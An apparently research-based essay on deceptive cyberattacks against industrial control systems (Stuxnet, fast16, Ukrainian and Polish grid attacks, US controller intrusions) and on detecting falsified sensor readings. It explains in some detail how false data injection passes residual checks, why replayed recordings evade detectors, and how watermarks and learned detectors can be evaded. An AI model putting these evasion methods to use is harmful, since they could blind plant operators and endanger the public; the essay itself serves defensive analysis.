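In his 2013 article "Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare", the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that the difficulty of preparing such an attack makes offence harder and defence more feasible than people generally assume. An operation that needs spies, a replica plant and years of work favours states that are already strong, and even they cannot be sure of the result. He estimated that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily. In *Age of Deception* (2025), Lindsay extends the argument to secret operations in general. He argues that they depend more on clandestine organisations and vulnerable institutions than on sophisticated technology, and that the complexity that helps attackers deceive others can also lead them to deceive themselves.

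Langner agrees that Stuxnet took a state's resources but argues that its successors won't need them. Natanz was a secret, one-off plant, while power stations and chemical works use standard equipment from a few suppliers, so an engineer who knows one such plant already knows a good deal about the next. The manufacturer is also unlikely to remove the testing feature that let Stuxnet overwrite a controller's inputs. Once a specialist has worked out the method, others can package it as a tool for less skilled people. An attacker with many ordinary targets can also tolerate some failures.

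The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Langner's lower-budget attacker saves money largely by giving up the disguise, and may even want the victim to know. That makes the physical damage easier to repeat, but not necessarily the years-long deception of a plant's staff, which Lindsay's argument fits best. A deception that had to last only a few minutes would fall between these two cases, because the attacker would not need to explain away a growing number of broken machines.

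In the later account for OTbase, Langner admitted that the wave of attacks he feared in 2010 had not arrived in the following decade. That fits Lindsay's view, but a lack of motive would explain it equally well. Langner said in 2013 that nobody knew why America's adversaries had not yet tried.

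## What have other attacks shown operators, or hidden from them?

Known attacks on industrial systems have rarely deceived operators for long. In Ukraine, Poland and the United States, operators mostly lost their screens, or saw correct screens while someone else worked the controls. Apart from Stuxnet, the clearest example of a lasting false display is fast16, a program that altered the results of engineering calculations and, like Stuxnet, probably targeted Iran's nuclear work.

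### fast16 and the second computer

fast16 dates from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until April 2026, when Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade and Vitaly Kamluk published their analysis in SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026). SentinelLABS is the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. The malware did not touch any machinery. It waited on a Windows computer until someone opened one of a few specialised simulation programs, then changed some of the program's instructions as Windows read them from the disk. The simulation ran as usual but gave wrong numbers. Engineers run such simulations to find out how a design will behave before they build it, so the graph on the screen may be their only view of what they are studying.

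fast16's makers seem to have prepared for engineers who check a doubtful result by running the calculation again on another computer. The malware copied itself to other Windows computers on the same network, using ordinary file sharing and weak administrator passwords. SentinelLABS concluded that the makers wanted equivalent errors across a whole facility, which would make it less likely that a second computer would give a different result.

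A second computer on the same site would probably have given a wrong answer too, but only if it was on the same network, ran a version of the simulation software that fast16 could alter, and had none of the 18 security products that the malware checked for before installing itself. A laptop that had never joined the network would have given the right answer. These conclusions come from the code, and no public record shows what any victim's computers displayed.

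Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault or intrusion makes several apparently separate sources wrong together. At Natanz, the screens all showed the same readings because they took them from the same controller. With fast16, the computers did their own calculations but still got matching results because the same malware had infected them all.

Switching to a different program might not have helped either. Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May 2026, confirmed that the malware targeted two competing simulation packages, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, in up to ten builds. The size of the error varied between some builds, so two versions could both have been wrong by different amounts.

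### What fast16 was for

SentinelLABS could not establish which program was the target, but it listed three candidates, used for work such as crash testing, structural analysis and modelling water. Soon afterwards, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent study of the altered arithmetic, favoured LS-DYNA but offered no solid proof. It tentatively suggested that the tampering made a material look stronger than it was, so that a real part would fail early.

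Symantec's later analysis is better evidence because Symantec matched the malware's rules to particular programs and worked out when the tampering switched on. The tampering happened only in simulations of high explosives compressing uranium, the process that sets off an implosion-type nuclear weapon. Symantec concluded that the malware's makers were trying to disrupt nuclear weapons research.

The case that Iran was the target is strong but circumstantial. David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, cites the timing, the access the malware's makers needed and the focus on uranium in Kim Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, published in Zero Day. He does not rule out North Korea or Syria. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before fast16.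 Albright thinks the work continued on a much smaller scale, mostly as computer simulations, which would have made them an attractive target.

Analysts are less sure what the engineers saw. Symantec's researchers told Zetter that the false data made the pressure in the uranium look too low, so that a working design seemed to fail. Their written report leaves open whether users saw a false failure, a false success or just odd results. If Zetter's account is right, fast16 showed engineers a problem that didn't exist, whereas Stuxnet hid a real one.

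Albright expects the invented problem would have led the engineers to scrutinise their own design. They might have changed it or reworked their assumptions, then got another disappointing result from the next simulation. He doubts the false results ever led to a physical accident. He thinks the aim was to waste the team's time and damage its morale. Langner thinks Stuxnet was meant to do much the same to the engineers at Natanz.

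The users may have suspected the software. Symantec noticed that the malware's rules for one older version of a simulation program seem to come after the rules for a newer version. If the makers added rules as they needed them, the users may have gone back to the older version when the results looked wrong, and the makers then added rules for that version too. That would also mean the makers kept learning what the users had installed. However, this is a lot to infer from the order of a list, and Symantec calls the evidence anecdotal.

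### Correct screens without control

On 23 December 2015, operators at an electricity distributor in western Ukraine watched a cursor move across a screen and open circuit breakers. An intruder was using the company's own control software remotely. The operators could not regain control of the mouse, and the intruder soon logged them out. Two other distributors suffered similar attacks within about half an hour, and roughly 225,000 customers lost power for up to several hours.

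At first, the operators' displays were correct. The operators knew at once that someone was attacking them, and crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The intruders then interfered with what the operators could see. They disabled devices that linked the control rooms to the substations and ran KillDisk, malware that, according to MITRE, erases system logs and the part of a disk that a computer needs to start. They also flooded a call centre with calls, which made it harder for customers to report a loss of power. Those reports give an electricity company information that doesn't depend on its control system.

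Operators can have a correct picture of a plant and still not recognize an attack. On 29 December 2025 a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped at a Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by Poland's national computer security incident team, CERT Polska, reports that an intruder had stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with a password. The staff could see that the turbine was down. But maintenance was under way, and they assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, so they reported the stoppage only for information.

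CERT Polska investigated because it knew about other attacks on the same day, and it needed more than three months to work out how the intruder got into the plant. By then much of the evidence was gone. The operators had sensibly reset the controllers to get the plant running again, but this deleted the logs, and the intruder had wrecked the device used to get in. Heat supplies never stopped. The maintenance work gave the staff an innocent explanation, much as the IR-1's poor record did at Natanz, so the intruder did not need a false display to mislead them about the cause.

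The intruder also looked at the plant's SCADA system several times during the attack, including at the very end. CERT Polska thinks the last visit was most likely to check the damage, which would work only if the operators' screen was accurate.

Triton, the malware that intruders used at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, is harder to classify. It targeted the safety controllers, separate computers that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. While the intruders were altering the controllers' program, some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. No public account describes false readings on the operators' screens. Operators would have seen correct temperatures and pressures but wrongly believed that a working safety system protected the plant.

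The Saudi plant shut down because redundant processors inside a safety controller no longer agreed on the program they were running. A twin controller would not have helped at Natanz, but redundant parts can expose an intruder who fails to change all of them in the same way, as apparently happened at the Saudi plant.

### Lost pictures

The other Polish attacks of 29 December 2025 were much cruder. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, where intruders damaged the controllers at the substations connecting the farms to the grid. Some controllers received corrupted software and restarted endlessly, and others lost their files. The companies that run the local grids could no longer monitor the farms or control them remotely, but the farms went on generating electricity. This was a plain case of loss of view, because the process itself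 was still running normally.

At some sites the intruders also wiped the computer that displayed the substation's condition. They had changed that computer's settings three weeks earlier, so they had time to try falsifying the display instead. That might not have been worth the effort, because such substations usually have no staff on site and a false picture would have fooled few people. To deceive the grid companies, the intruders would have had to send them false reports over the communication link, but they broke that link.

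Later in the same day's campaign, at a much larger heat plant, security software blocked the intruders' attempt to wipe the plant's computers.

In January 2024 an attack on a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, left hundreds of apartment buildings without proper heat for about two days in freezing weather. The attack involved malware called FrostyGoop. According to MITRE, the intruders replaced the software on the heating controllers with an older version that lacked monitoring. Dragos, the security firm whose report MITRE cites, also found that the controllers reported inaccurate measurements, which made the heating system run incorrectly. Without monitoring, though, the operators would have had trouble seeing any values, including the false ones.

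In a campaign that began in November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and calling itself CyberAv3ngers broke into at least 75 devices in the United States. MITRE records that the group put its own graphic in place of the normal picture on the small screens attached to industrial controllers. Operators could not read the equipment's condition, but they could hardly miss the intrusion.

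The same thing happened on a larger scale, without the graphic, in July 2026. The FBI reported that since 27 July intruders had changed the network addresses and passwords of controllers at water utilities in at least seven states, and that the utilities had lost monitoring and control as a result. MITRE lists water towers and lift stations, which pump sewage uphill, among the equipment that operators could no longer monitor. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* gives the official count of exposed systems that intruders targeted during July, though not all of them necessarily lost monitoring.

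It is not clear who attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. At the end of July, the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, noted that investigators had not publicly blamed anyone. In NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026), Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, says the attacks appear to be a warning shot from Iran. That is an informed opinion, but the agencies have more firmly attributed a different set of intrusions, in which the screens did not simply go dark.

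### Altered data on working screens

Intrusions that began by March 2026 affected controllers in the energy, water and government sectors. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which seven American agencies published in April and expanded on 22 July, attributes them to a group affiliated with Iran. The agencies say the group reached controllers that their owners had connected directly to the internet.

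The agencies state that the intruders altered data on operators' displays. They also found that changes to the controllers' programs had disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so that equipment could become unsafe "without notifying operators of the anomalies". At one site, the intruders loaded a program that preserved the instructions for downstream equipment but overrode those that kept conditions within safe limits.

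This resembles parts of Stuxnet, in that the controller keeps doing some of its normal work while its protection no longer functions and the alarms stay silent. But the agencies do not describe what the altered screens showed. The numbers could have been normal, alarming or nonsensical, and only normal-looking numbers would have hidden the intrusion. The agencies also do not report that anyone recorded real readings and played them back.

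The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a more definite claim, which begins "Operators see normal displays" and adds that no alerts sound. The agencies' findings support the claim about alerts but do not establish that the displays looked normal, and the newspaper's wider discussion was about what intruders who tamper with controllers could do. It is therefore fair to call this a false-display attack, but not to assume that it fooled operators as Stuxnet did.

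MITRE classifies the case as loss of view because the altered displays may disrupt the operators' view. Manipulation of view would fit at least as well, and both labels could apply if the intrusion removed some data and changed other data.

The other known case of false data on industrial screens is the December 2016 attack that cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The malware, Industroyer, opened breakers by sending commands in the communication protocols substations use. MITRE records that one of its modules also sent a status that the target system interpreted as a main measurement being out of limits. This could mislead operators about the state of the protective relays, the devices that detect a fault and disconnect the faulty equipment.

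This single misleading status was far simpler than Stuxnet's recording of a whole cascade, and it reported trouble where Stuxnet reported none. Industroyer's makers do not seem to have relied on it for long, because the malware also included a wiper that overwrote files and left the computer unusable, so operators would soon have lost the screen showing the status. MITRE's entry describes what the code could do but doesn't mention any operator who believed the false status.

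### The cases compared

The table classifies each attack by what the operators saw. The last column separates noticing that something was wrong from recognising an intrusion, because in several cases the first came long before the second.

| Attack | What the operators or engineers saw | Type of picture | What they could tell at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16, from 2005 | Wrong simulation results | False | Perhaps that the results were odd, but apparently not why |
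| Stuxnet, about 2007 to 2010 | Normal pressures, then normal speeds | False | That centrifuges were breaking, but not why |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Breakers opening, then dead computers | True without control, then none | That someone was attacking them |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Possibly a misleading status, then dead computers | Briefly false, then none | That the power was out |
| Triton, 2017 | Probably correct readings, then a shutdown | True, with altered protection | That the plant had stopped |
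| CyberAv3ngers, from 2023 | The intruders' own graphic | None | That someone had broken in |
| Lviv heating, 2024 | No monitoring from the heating controllers | None, after false values in the controllers | That the heating had failed |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | No contact with the substations | None | That the link had failed |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | A stopped turbine and locked controllers | True without control | That the plant had stopped; they blamed a contractor |
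| US controllers, from March 2026 | Altered data and missing alarms | False, though nobody has published what it showed | Unclear |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | No contact with pumps and towers | None | That they were locked out |

The categories overlap because several intruders changed their approach partway through. In both Ukraine attacks, the intruders finished by wiping the computers. A false picture or a working screen was useful to them only until the breakers opened. After that, they gained more by slowing the repair.

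### Did Stuxnet found a method?

The public record contains no clear copy of Stuxnet's central idea, which was to feed a plant's operators and its control program false but convincing signs of normal operation. This suggests that Stuxnet did not found a lasting method. In 2025 MITRE listed only two examples of manipulation of view, Stuxnet and Industroyer. Glexia, a security company that republishes MITRE's data, still showed the same two in May 2026. A more recent MITRE list, for loss of view, has nine entries, including Industroyer's wiper.

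These counts are only a rough guide. MITRE collects examples from published reports and decides how to classify them. If it had filed the American intrusions of 2026 under manipulation of view, the shorter list would have grown by half. The collection also covers industrial systems, so it would not include fast16's simulations or an attack on a military radar picture. Even so, the gap is large, and the individual cases follow the same pattern.

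Stuxnet may not have been the first of its kind either. SentinelLABS puts fast16 at least five years ahead of it, which is true if one counts from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. But Zero Day reports that Stuxnet's makers registered domains for it in November 2005, only months after fast16's makers built the surviving copy, so Zetter treats the two as contemporaries. She also reports evidence that the United States, Israel or an ally made fast16, including the appearance of its name in a leaked American list with an instruction to operators to leave it alone. If she is right, the two best deceptions on record came from one group of allied governments working on one problem, which looks more like a single campaign than the start of a general practice.

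There are three plausible reasons why so few others have followed.

**Blinding operators takes less expertise than deceiving them.** The intruders in Poland used default passwords and damaged devices one after another, partly by automated means. They did not need to know what a wind farm's screen shows in normal operation, whereas Stuxnet's disguise depended on that kind of knowledge. Vikram Thakur of Symantec called the expertise behind fast16 "massive" because its makers had to understand both the software and the physics.

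But the American intrusions complicate this explanation. The group changed data on displays using the manufacturers' own programming software, and it reached many of its victims simply because their controllers were connected to the internet. Changing a number on a screen can evidently be easy, but keeping everything operators see convincing for months is hard.

**Unlike Stuxnet's makers, most attackers want people to notice.** CERT Polska compared the Polish attacks to arson and noted that they came during snowstorms shortly before New Year's Eve. CyberAv3ngers advertised itself on its victims' screens. A blackout or a cold apartment building puts pressure on a government because the public feels it, and a false display in the control room cannot hide it from the public.

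This explains the Ukrainian and Polish cases better than difficulty does, because the intruders there had the skill and access to attempt more. In Poland they had been inside some networks for weeks. It fits the American intrusions less well, since disabling alarms helps keep people from noticing. But the agencies think the group wanted to cause disruption, and a hidden change can lead to a visible accident.

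**Successful deceptions may go unreported.** Operators who are deceived don't know there is anything to report, as they would with a blank screen, so investigators have to find the code some other way. This can take years, as it did with fast16. Someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal in October 2017, and almost no antivirus product recognised it. According to Zetter, Guerrero-Saade found the copy in 2019 but couldn't decipher it for years, until he and Kamluk used AI to work out its purpose. By then fast16 was about twenty years old. Attacks can also go unrecognised without a false display. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant blamed human error until CERT Polska investigated.

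MITRE's lists almost certainly undercount deceptions more than they undercount blank screens, though nobody can say by how much. Investigators found fast16 late, which is evidence that others could still be hidden, but not that there are many. Cost and the wish for visible damage are enough to explain the attacks on record, but we can't tell from them how often a patient state has done what Stuxnet did and kept it secret.

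## When can falsified readings be detected from the readings themselves?

A check that uses only the readings can expose an intruder who changes some of them carelessly, but not one who controls all of them and can supply what a healthy plant would have sent. Most real cases fall between these two, and detection then depends on what the intruder cannot reach or does not know.

### Checking meters against each other

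Power companies run a standard version of this check because meters fail. The control centre uses readings from meters across the grid to estimate the grid's state, the small set of quantities from which engineers can calculate the rest. The readings overlap because there are more meters than unknown quantities. Software finds the state that best fits all the readings, then subtracts what each meter should show in that state from what it did show. The difference is the residual. If the residual is larger than a threshold, the software treats at least one reading as bad. Engineers set the threshold according to how often they will accept a false alarm from ordinary meter errors.

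*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) models the readings as z = Hx + e, where z is the list of readings, x is the state, e is the meters' random error, and H is a table of numbers that relates each reading to the state. The residual is z − Hx̂, where x̂ is the estimated state.

They proved that an attacker who knows H and can change the right meters can defeat this check. The attacker picks an error c to put into the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

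(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This equals the residual from the true readings, so if those would have passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large c is. Liu and colleagues call this a false data injection attack.

For example, suppose three meters read x1, x2 and x1 − x2.

| Case | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Meter 1 minus meter 2 | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
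| Attacker changes meters 1 and 3 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Attacker changes meter 1 only | 12 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Attacker changes meters 1 and 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the second row, the attacker wants x1 to look 2 higher than it is, so they raise both the first and third readings by 2, and the meters still agree. In the third row, the attacker cannot alter the third reading, so the meters disagree by 2.

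The operator can tell from the mismatch that something is wrong, but not which meter is at fault. The first meter could be reading 2 too high, or either of the others 2 too low. If the three meters are equally accurate, the best-fitting estimate spreads the error evenly and gives 11.33, 4.67 and 6.67, which matches neither the true values nor the falsified readings.

Protecting the third meter is not enough either, as the last row shows. With m meters and n unknowns, Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always find false readings that pass. In this example, that is two meters. The attacker raises the first two readings by 2, and the untouched third meter still agrees with them. Protecting the third meter does prevent the attacker from falsifying the difference between x1 and x2. To rule out every such attack, the defenders must protect at least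 n meters.

An attacker may need only a few of a large grid's meters. In simulations on standard test grids, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker with access to the best meters for the purpose usually needed only 10 of the 1,122 on the largest grid to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity. When the attacker instead got a random 30 percent of the meters, undetectable false readings were possible about 60 percent of the time on the largest grid and about 10 percent of the time on the next largest.

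In a longer journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) acknowledge practical obstacles to the attack. The attacker needs the grid's current layout, which changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and many of the meters are in guarded substations. The proof also uses a simplified model of electricity flow that becomes less accurate on large grids. Experienced operators might notice oddities that the software does not flag. These obstacles would stop most intruders, but Stuxnet's makers had gathered comparably detailed knowledge of Natanz.

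### Why old recordings pass

An intruder who uses replay does not need to know H, because the plant has already produced readings that agree with each other and the intruder only has to record them. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* considers an attacker who does this at a plant in steady operation, and compares the attack to intruders replaying security video.

A better check also follows the plant over time. The software uses a model of the plant to predict each reading from its latest estimate of the plant's state and the commands the controller has just sent. It raises an alarm if the predictions miss by more than ordinary noise would explain. In 2009 the control engineers Bruno Sinopoli and Yilin Mo worked out when replayed readings pass this check too.

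When the recording starts, the software's estimate describes the plant now and the readings describe it at an earlier time, so the two differ. The software keeps correcting its estimate towards the readings, and the estimating and controlling rules together determine whether the gap shrinks or grows. If it shrinks at every step, the estimate soon follows the recording, and the remaining errors are the same ordinary noise that the plant produced on the day of the recording. If it grows, the predictions get worse until the alarm sounds. For example, after three steps, a gap of 8 falls to 1 if it halves at each step and rises to 64 if it doubles.

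*Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) calls the detector "completely useless" in the first case. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) describes the same failure as a detection rate that falls during a replay until it equals the false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of normal readings will then flag about 1 percent of replayed ones, so its alarms don't help distinguish the two.

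A replayed recording has to match current operating conditions to pass as live readings. *DynaMark* (2025), a study of machine-tool controllers, assumes that the attacker replays readings recorded under the same conditions, in which case the prediction errors look normal. Stuxnet waited a long time for the plant to settle so that its recording would match too.

Stuxnet's recording also had a weakness that this theory leaves out. These detectors test whether the noise is the right size, but not whether it repeats. Real gauges almost never produce exactly the same fluctuations twice in a row, so a simple search for exact repeats would probably have found a 21-second loop within a minute or two. But someone would have had to think to run that search, and a longer recording played only once would have contained no repeats.

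### Watermarks

Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal, called a watermark, to the controller's commands. The defenders know the signal, so they can check the readings for the plant's response to it. An old recording contains the response to an earlier signal instead.

Suppose a controller nudges a valve up or down at random every second, and the pressure follows. Today's nudges are up, down, down, up, and live readings show the pressure making the same four moves. A replayed recording from last week shows the pressure going up, up, down, down, because it followed last week's nudges. Only two of those four moves match today's nudges, about what chance would give. Noise in a real plant hides some of the matches, so the comparison needs many more nudges. Over hundreds of them, it is easy to tell live readings, which match nearly every nudge, from a recording, which matches about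 half.

The watermark makes control worse because the plant no longer gets the best commands, so it holds its target less accurately or works its valves harder. A stronger signal exposes a replay sooner but disturbs the plant more. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, therefore look for the signal that gives the best chance of detection for a given loss of performance. Natanz might not have had much performance to give up, because its centrifuges tolerated very little extra pressure.

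*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) tests watermarking on a robot that works near a person and steers by a camera that records colour and depth. During each attack, the researchers fed the robot images from a different run. The detector caught none of 30 replays without a watermark and 29 of 30 with one, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. But the watermarked version also raised a false alarm in 6 of 30 runs without an attack, while the version without a watermark raised none. Thirty runs is a small sample, so the true false-alarm rate could be well above or below one in five, but a rate close to that would be too high for a control room that has to take every alarm seriously.

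*Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* shows that Mo and Sinopoli's watermarking scheme catches attackers who eavesdrop on the system but do not try to learn how the plant behaves. An attacker who can infer the plant's response can evade it. A watermark generated and checked inside a controller that Stuxnet had taken over would probably not have helped either.

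### Sensors that only observe

*An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) describes watermarking as disturbing a system and checking its response, so defenders can use it only on a system they can disturb. The crew of a missile-warning satellite cannot use a watermark, because the satellite detects the heat of other people's rockets, which the crew does not control. A watermark can test the robot's camera, even though the camera moves nothing itself, because the controller moves the robot it watches.

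The closest substitute would be a known heat source on the ground, which the defenders could in principle switch on at secret, random times to check that the satellite reports it. If the report never came, the crew would know that the picture was old or that the sensor had failed. This would expose a replay, but not a false launch that an intruder had added to live data, because the test source would show up in that data too.

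Radar is different because it sends out its own pulses. It could vary them unpredictably and check that each echo matches its pulse, which is much closer to a watermark. This would only test the chain up to the receiver, so an intruder who altered the radar's reports later, in a processing computer, would not have to forge any echoes.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

Another approach is to compare the readings with the plant's own history, using software that learns from records of normal operation and flags anything unusual. The most useful recent test is Blakely's (2026) *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, from Argonne National Laboratory, which compared 11 such detectors on two processes. One was a real test facility that runs on liquid sodium and has 143 channels of measurements and commands. The other was a standard simulation of a chemical plant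 with 53 channels.

Blakely altered copies of normal operating records to imitate attacks. He fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.1 percent before looking at any results, which few studies do. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a rate of 0.1 percent produces about three false alarms a day, and 1 percent produces about 29.

The table shows the best result among classical statistical detectors and the best among neural networks for five of the nine kinds of alteration. Each figure is the fraction of altered moments that the detector flagged. The alterations were moderately severe, often going beyond the plant's normal behavior but staying within its allowed range.

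| Alteration | Sodium facility, classical | Sodium facility, neural | Simulation, classical | Simulation, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift with gaps in the data | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small changes that imitate an operator's | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Linked channels moved together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Artificial swings in flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

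None of the detectors in the study flagged the replays, including those in the two other families, which learn how channels influence each other. This is expected in theory, because replayed readings are normal readings and the detectors look for abnormal ones.

The results in the row for linked channels are more encouraging. Those alterations preserved the physical relations between measurements, much as adding Hc does, but the best classical detectors still caught them because they compared the readings with the plant's past as well as with each other, and the false values were unusual for that plant. False values kept within the everyday range would be much harder to detect, but the attacker could not change the readings by as much.

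The alterations a detector misses depend on what it measures. One detector in the study, which measured how fast readings change, did no better than chance on the sodium facility when an alteration raised a channel by a constant amount, because the rate of change stayed the same. It also scored frozen sensors as slightly less suspicious than healthy ones, because a healthy sensor always fluctuates a little. Detectors that compare levels caught the frozen sensors easily, but Blakely had frozen them far from their normal values. A sensor frozen at its normal value, as the rotor speeds at Natanz may have appeared, could well escape both kinds of detector.

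Blakely's main conclusion is that detection rates do not carry over from a simulation to a real plant. The classical methods caught all the false swings in flow on the simulator and almost none on the sodium facility. His own rates may not carry over to other plants either. The facility ran steadily for nearly the whole record, which included no startups or shutdowns, and normal behaviour is much harder to define during those periods. The detectors had also seen the data he used to set their thresholds, so they might raise more false alarms in use. None of his simulated attackers adapted to the detector. The study is a preprint.

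Other published scores are harder to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tests a physics-based detector on records from two water test beds where researchers staged attacks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were right, was 0.832 on one test bed and 0.615 on the other. The paper attributes the lower score partly to three of the 15 attacks, which altered readings by less than the normal noise. An F1 score does not show the number of daily false alarms, which determines whether operators keep the detector switched on. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) also cites earlier studies which found that the ranking of detectors can change substantially with the choice of score and test procedure.

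### Readings made to fool the detector

All of these rates describe attackers who ignore the detector, and attackers who take it into account do better. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) surveys several studies in which researchers generated false sensor readings that evaded learned detectors, including three presented at leading security conferences. These were research exercises, and the American and Polish intruders of 2025 and 2026 did not need such methods. But the studies show that a high detection rate against ordinary tampering is not a safe estimate of the rate against someone who has studied the detector.

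Attackers may also be able to learn how a plant behaves more easily than Stuxnet's makers could, who needed a working cascade to test on. Li notes in *Passive Methods for Detection of Subtle Process Variations* that physics-based simulators for nuclear reactors, chemical plants and other critical systems are on the open market, and that an attacker could use one to produce false readings that are physically consistent. The simulator would still have to match the target plant closely, which would be harder for a one-off like Natanz than for a standard power station.

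### What must stay out of the attacker's reach

A check on readings is a calculation, so it gives the same result whenever it gets the same inputs. If an intruder can supply exactly what a healthy plant would have sent, even a sophisticated check will pass. To catch a competent intruder, defenders therefore need at least one thing the intruder cannot control.

Detection can rely on a channel that the intruder cannot change, like the third meter in the example. It can also rely on a secret that the intruder would need to work out what a healthy plant would send, such as today's watermark, or on a physical effect that false readings do not cancel, such as the pitch of the rotors at Natanz or the gas in the dump system.

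*Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* classifies attackers by what they know about the system, what they can read and what they can change, and demonstrates several attacks on a laboratory rig of four water tanks. A replay attacker must read and change a lot of data but needs little knowledge of the system, which is why a fresh secret signal in the commands defeats the attack. An attacker who adds Hc to the readings must know the system and be able to change meters, but does not need to read them first. A protected meter can stop this attack, but a secret signal in the commands cannot, because the attacker adds the false amount to live readings that already contain the plant's response.

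Studies of detection often assume a gap in the attacker's knowledge or access without drawing attention to it. Researchers at Purdue University have staged attacks on the university's small research reactor, a rare source of real reactor data. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) falsified five of the reactor's signals, including the neutron population and the positions of the control rods. The study assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector, and that the detector received the same data as the operators. An intruder who controlled that data would therefore also control the detector's inputs, and the defence would depend on the intruder not knowing about the detector. A companion study, *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025), gave its attacker access to one layer of the reactor's network but not to the lowest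 layer, where someone could still take an unfalsified reading.

Against a competent intruder, defenders need at least one thing the intruder cannot reach, but that may not be enough, as the readings of 12, 6 and 6 showed. They also have to know that it is out of reach, and they cannot learn this from the readings. At a site infected with fast16, a second computer would also have looked independent.

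## Could a missile-warning console be made to show a false picture?

American warning consoles have already shown nuclear attacks that were not happening. On 9 November 1979, and twice in June 1980, screens at nuclear command posts showed Soviet missiles on their way. Investigators blamed test data for the first false alarm and a faulty chip for the other two. Crews recognized all three as false within minutes because they could compare the displays with the sensor data. An intruder who wanted crews to believe a false picture would have to prevent that comparison.

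### From the launch to the conference call

Much of what the public knows about the American warning path comes from the inquiry into those alarms, which the Senate Armed Services Committee assigned to two senators. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes which sensors fed which command post.

The infrared satellites would detect a missile first, shortly after launch. Pave Paws, a radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles, should detect them within minutes. An older set of radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), should detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites did. Confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics is called dual phenomenology. Things on the ground and in the atmosphere can look like a rocket's heat to a satellite, but they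 do not produce a missile's track on radar.

Four command posts received the results: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, in Nebraska; the Pentagon's command centre; and its backup in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws sent their data directly to all four. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on its findings. So for a submarine attack, an officer at SAC had two displays, one computed from the sensor data and one from NORAD's messages.

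An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the BMEWS radars about 15, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. A submarine-launched missile leaves far less time. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a spent rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine's missile off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a military aide at the White House, took the warning call at four in the morning and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

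When a sensor reported something, the posts conferred by telephone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD's command director called sensor sites around the world at once, while the Pentagon opened a "missile display conference" of duty officers. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and began steps to protect the forces. The last level, a "missile attack conference", would bring in the President, but Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had ever convened one.

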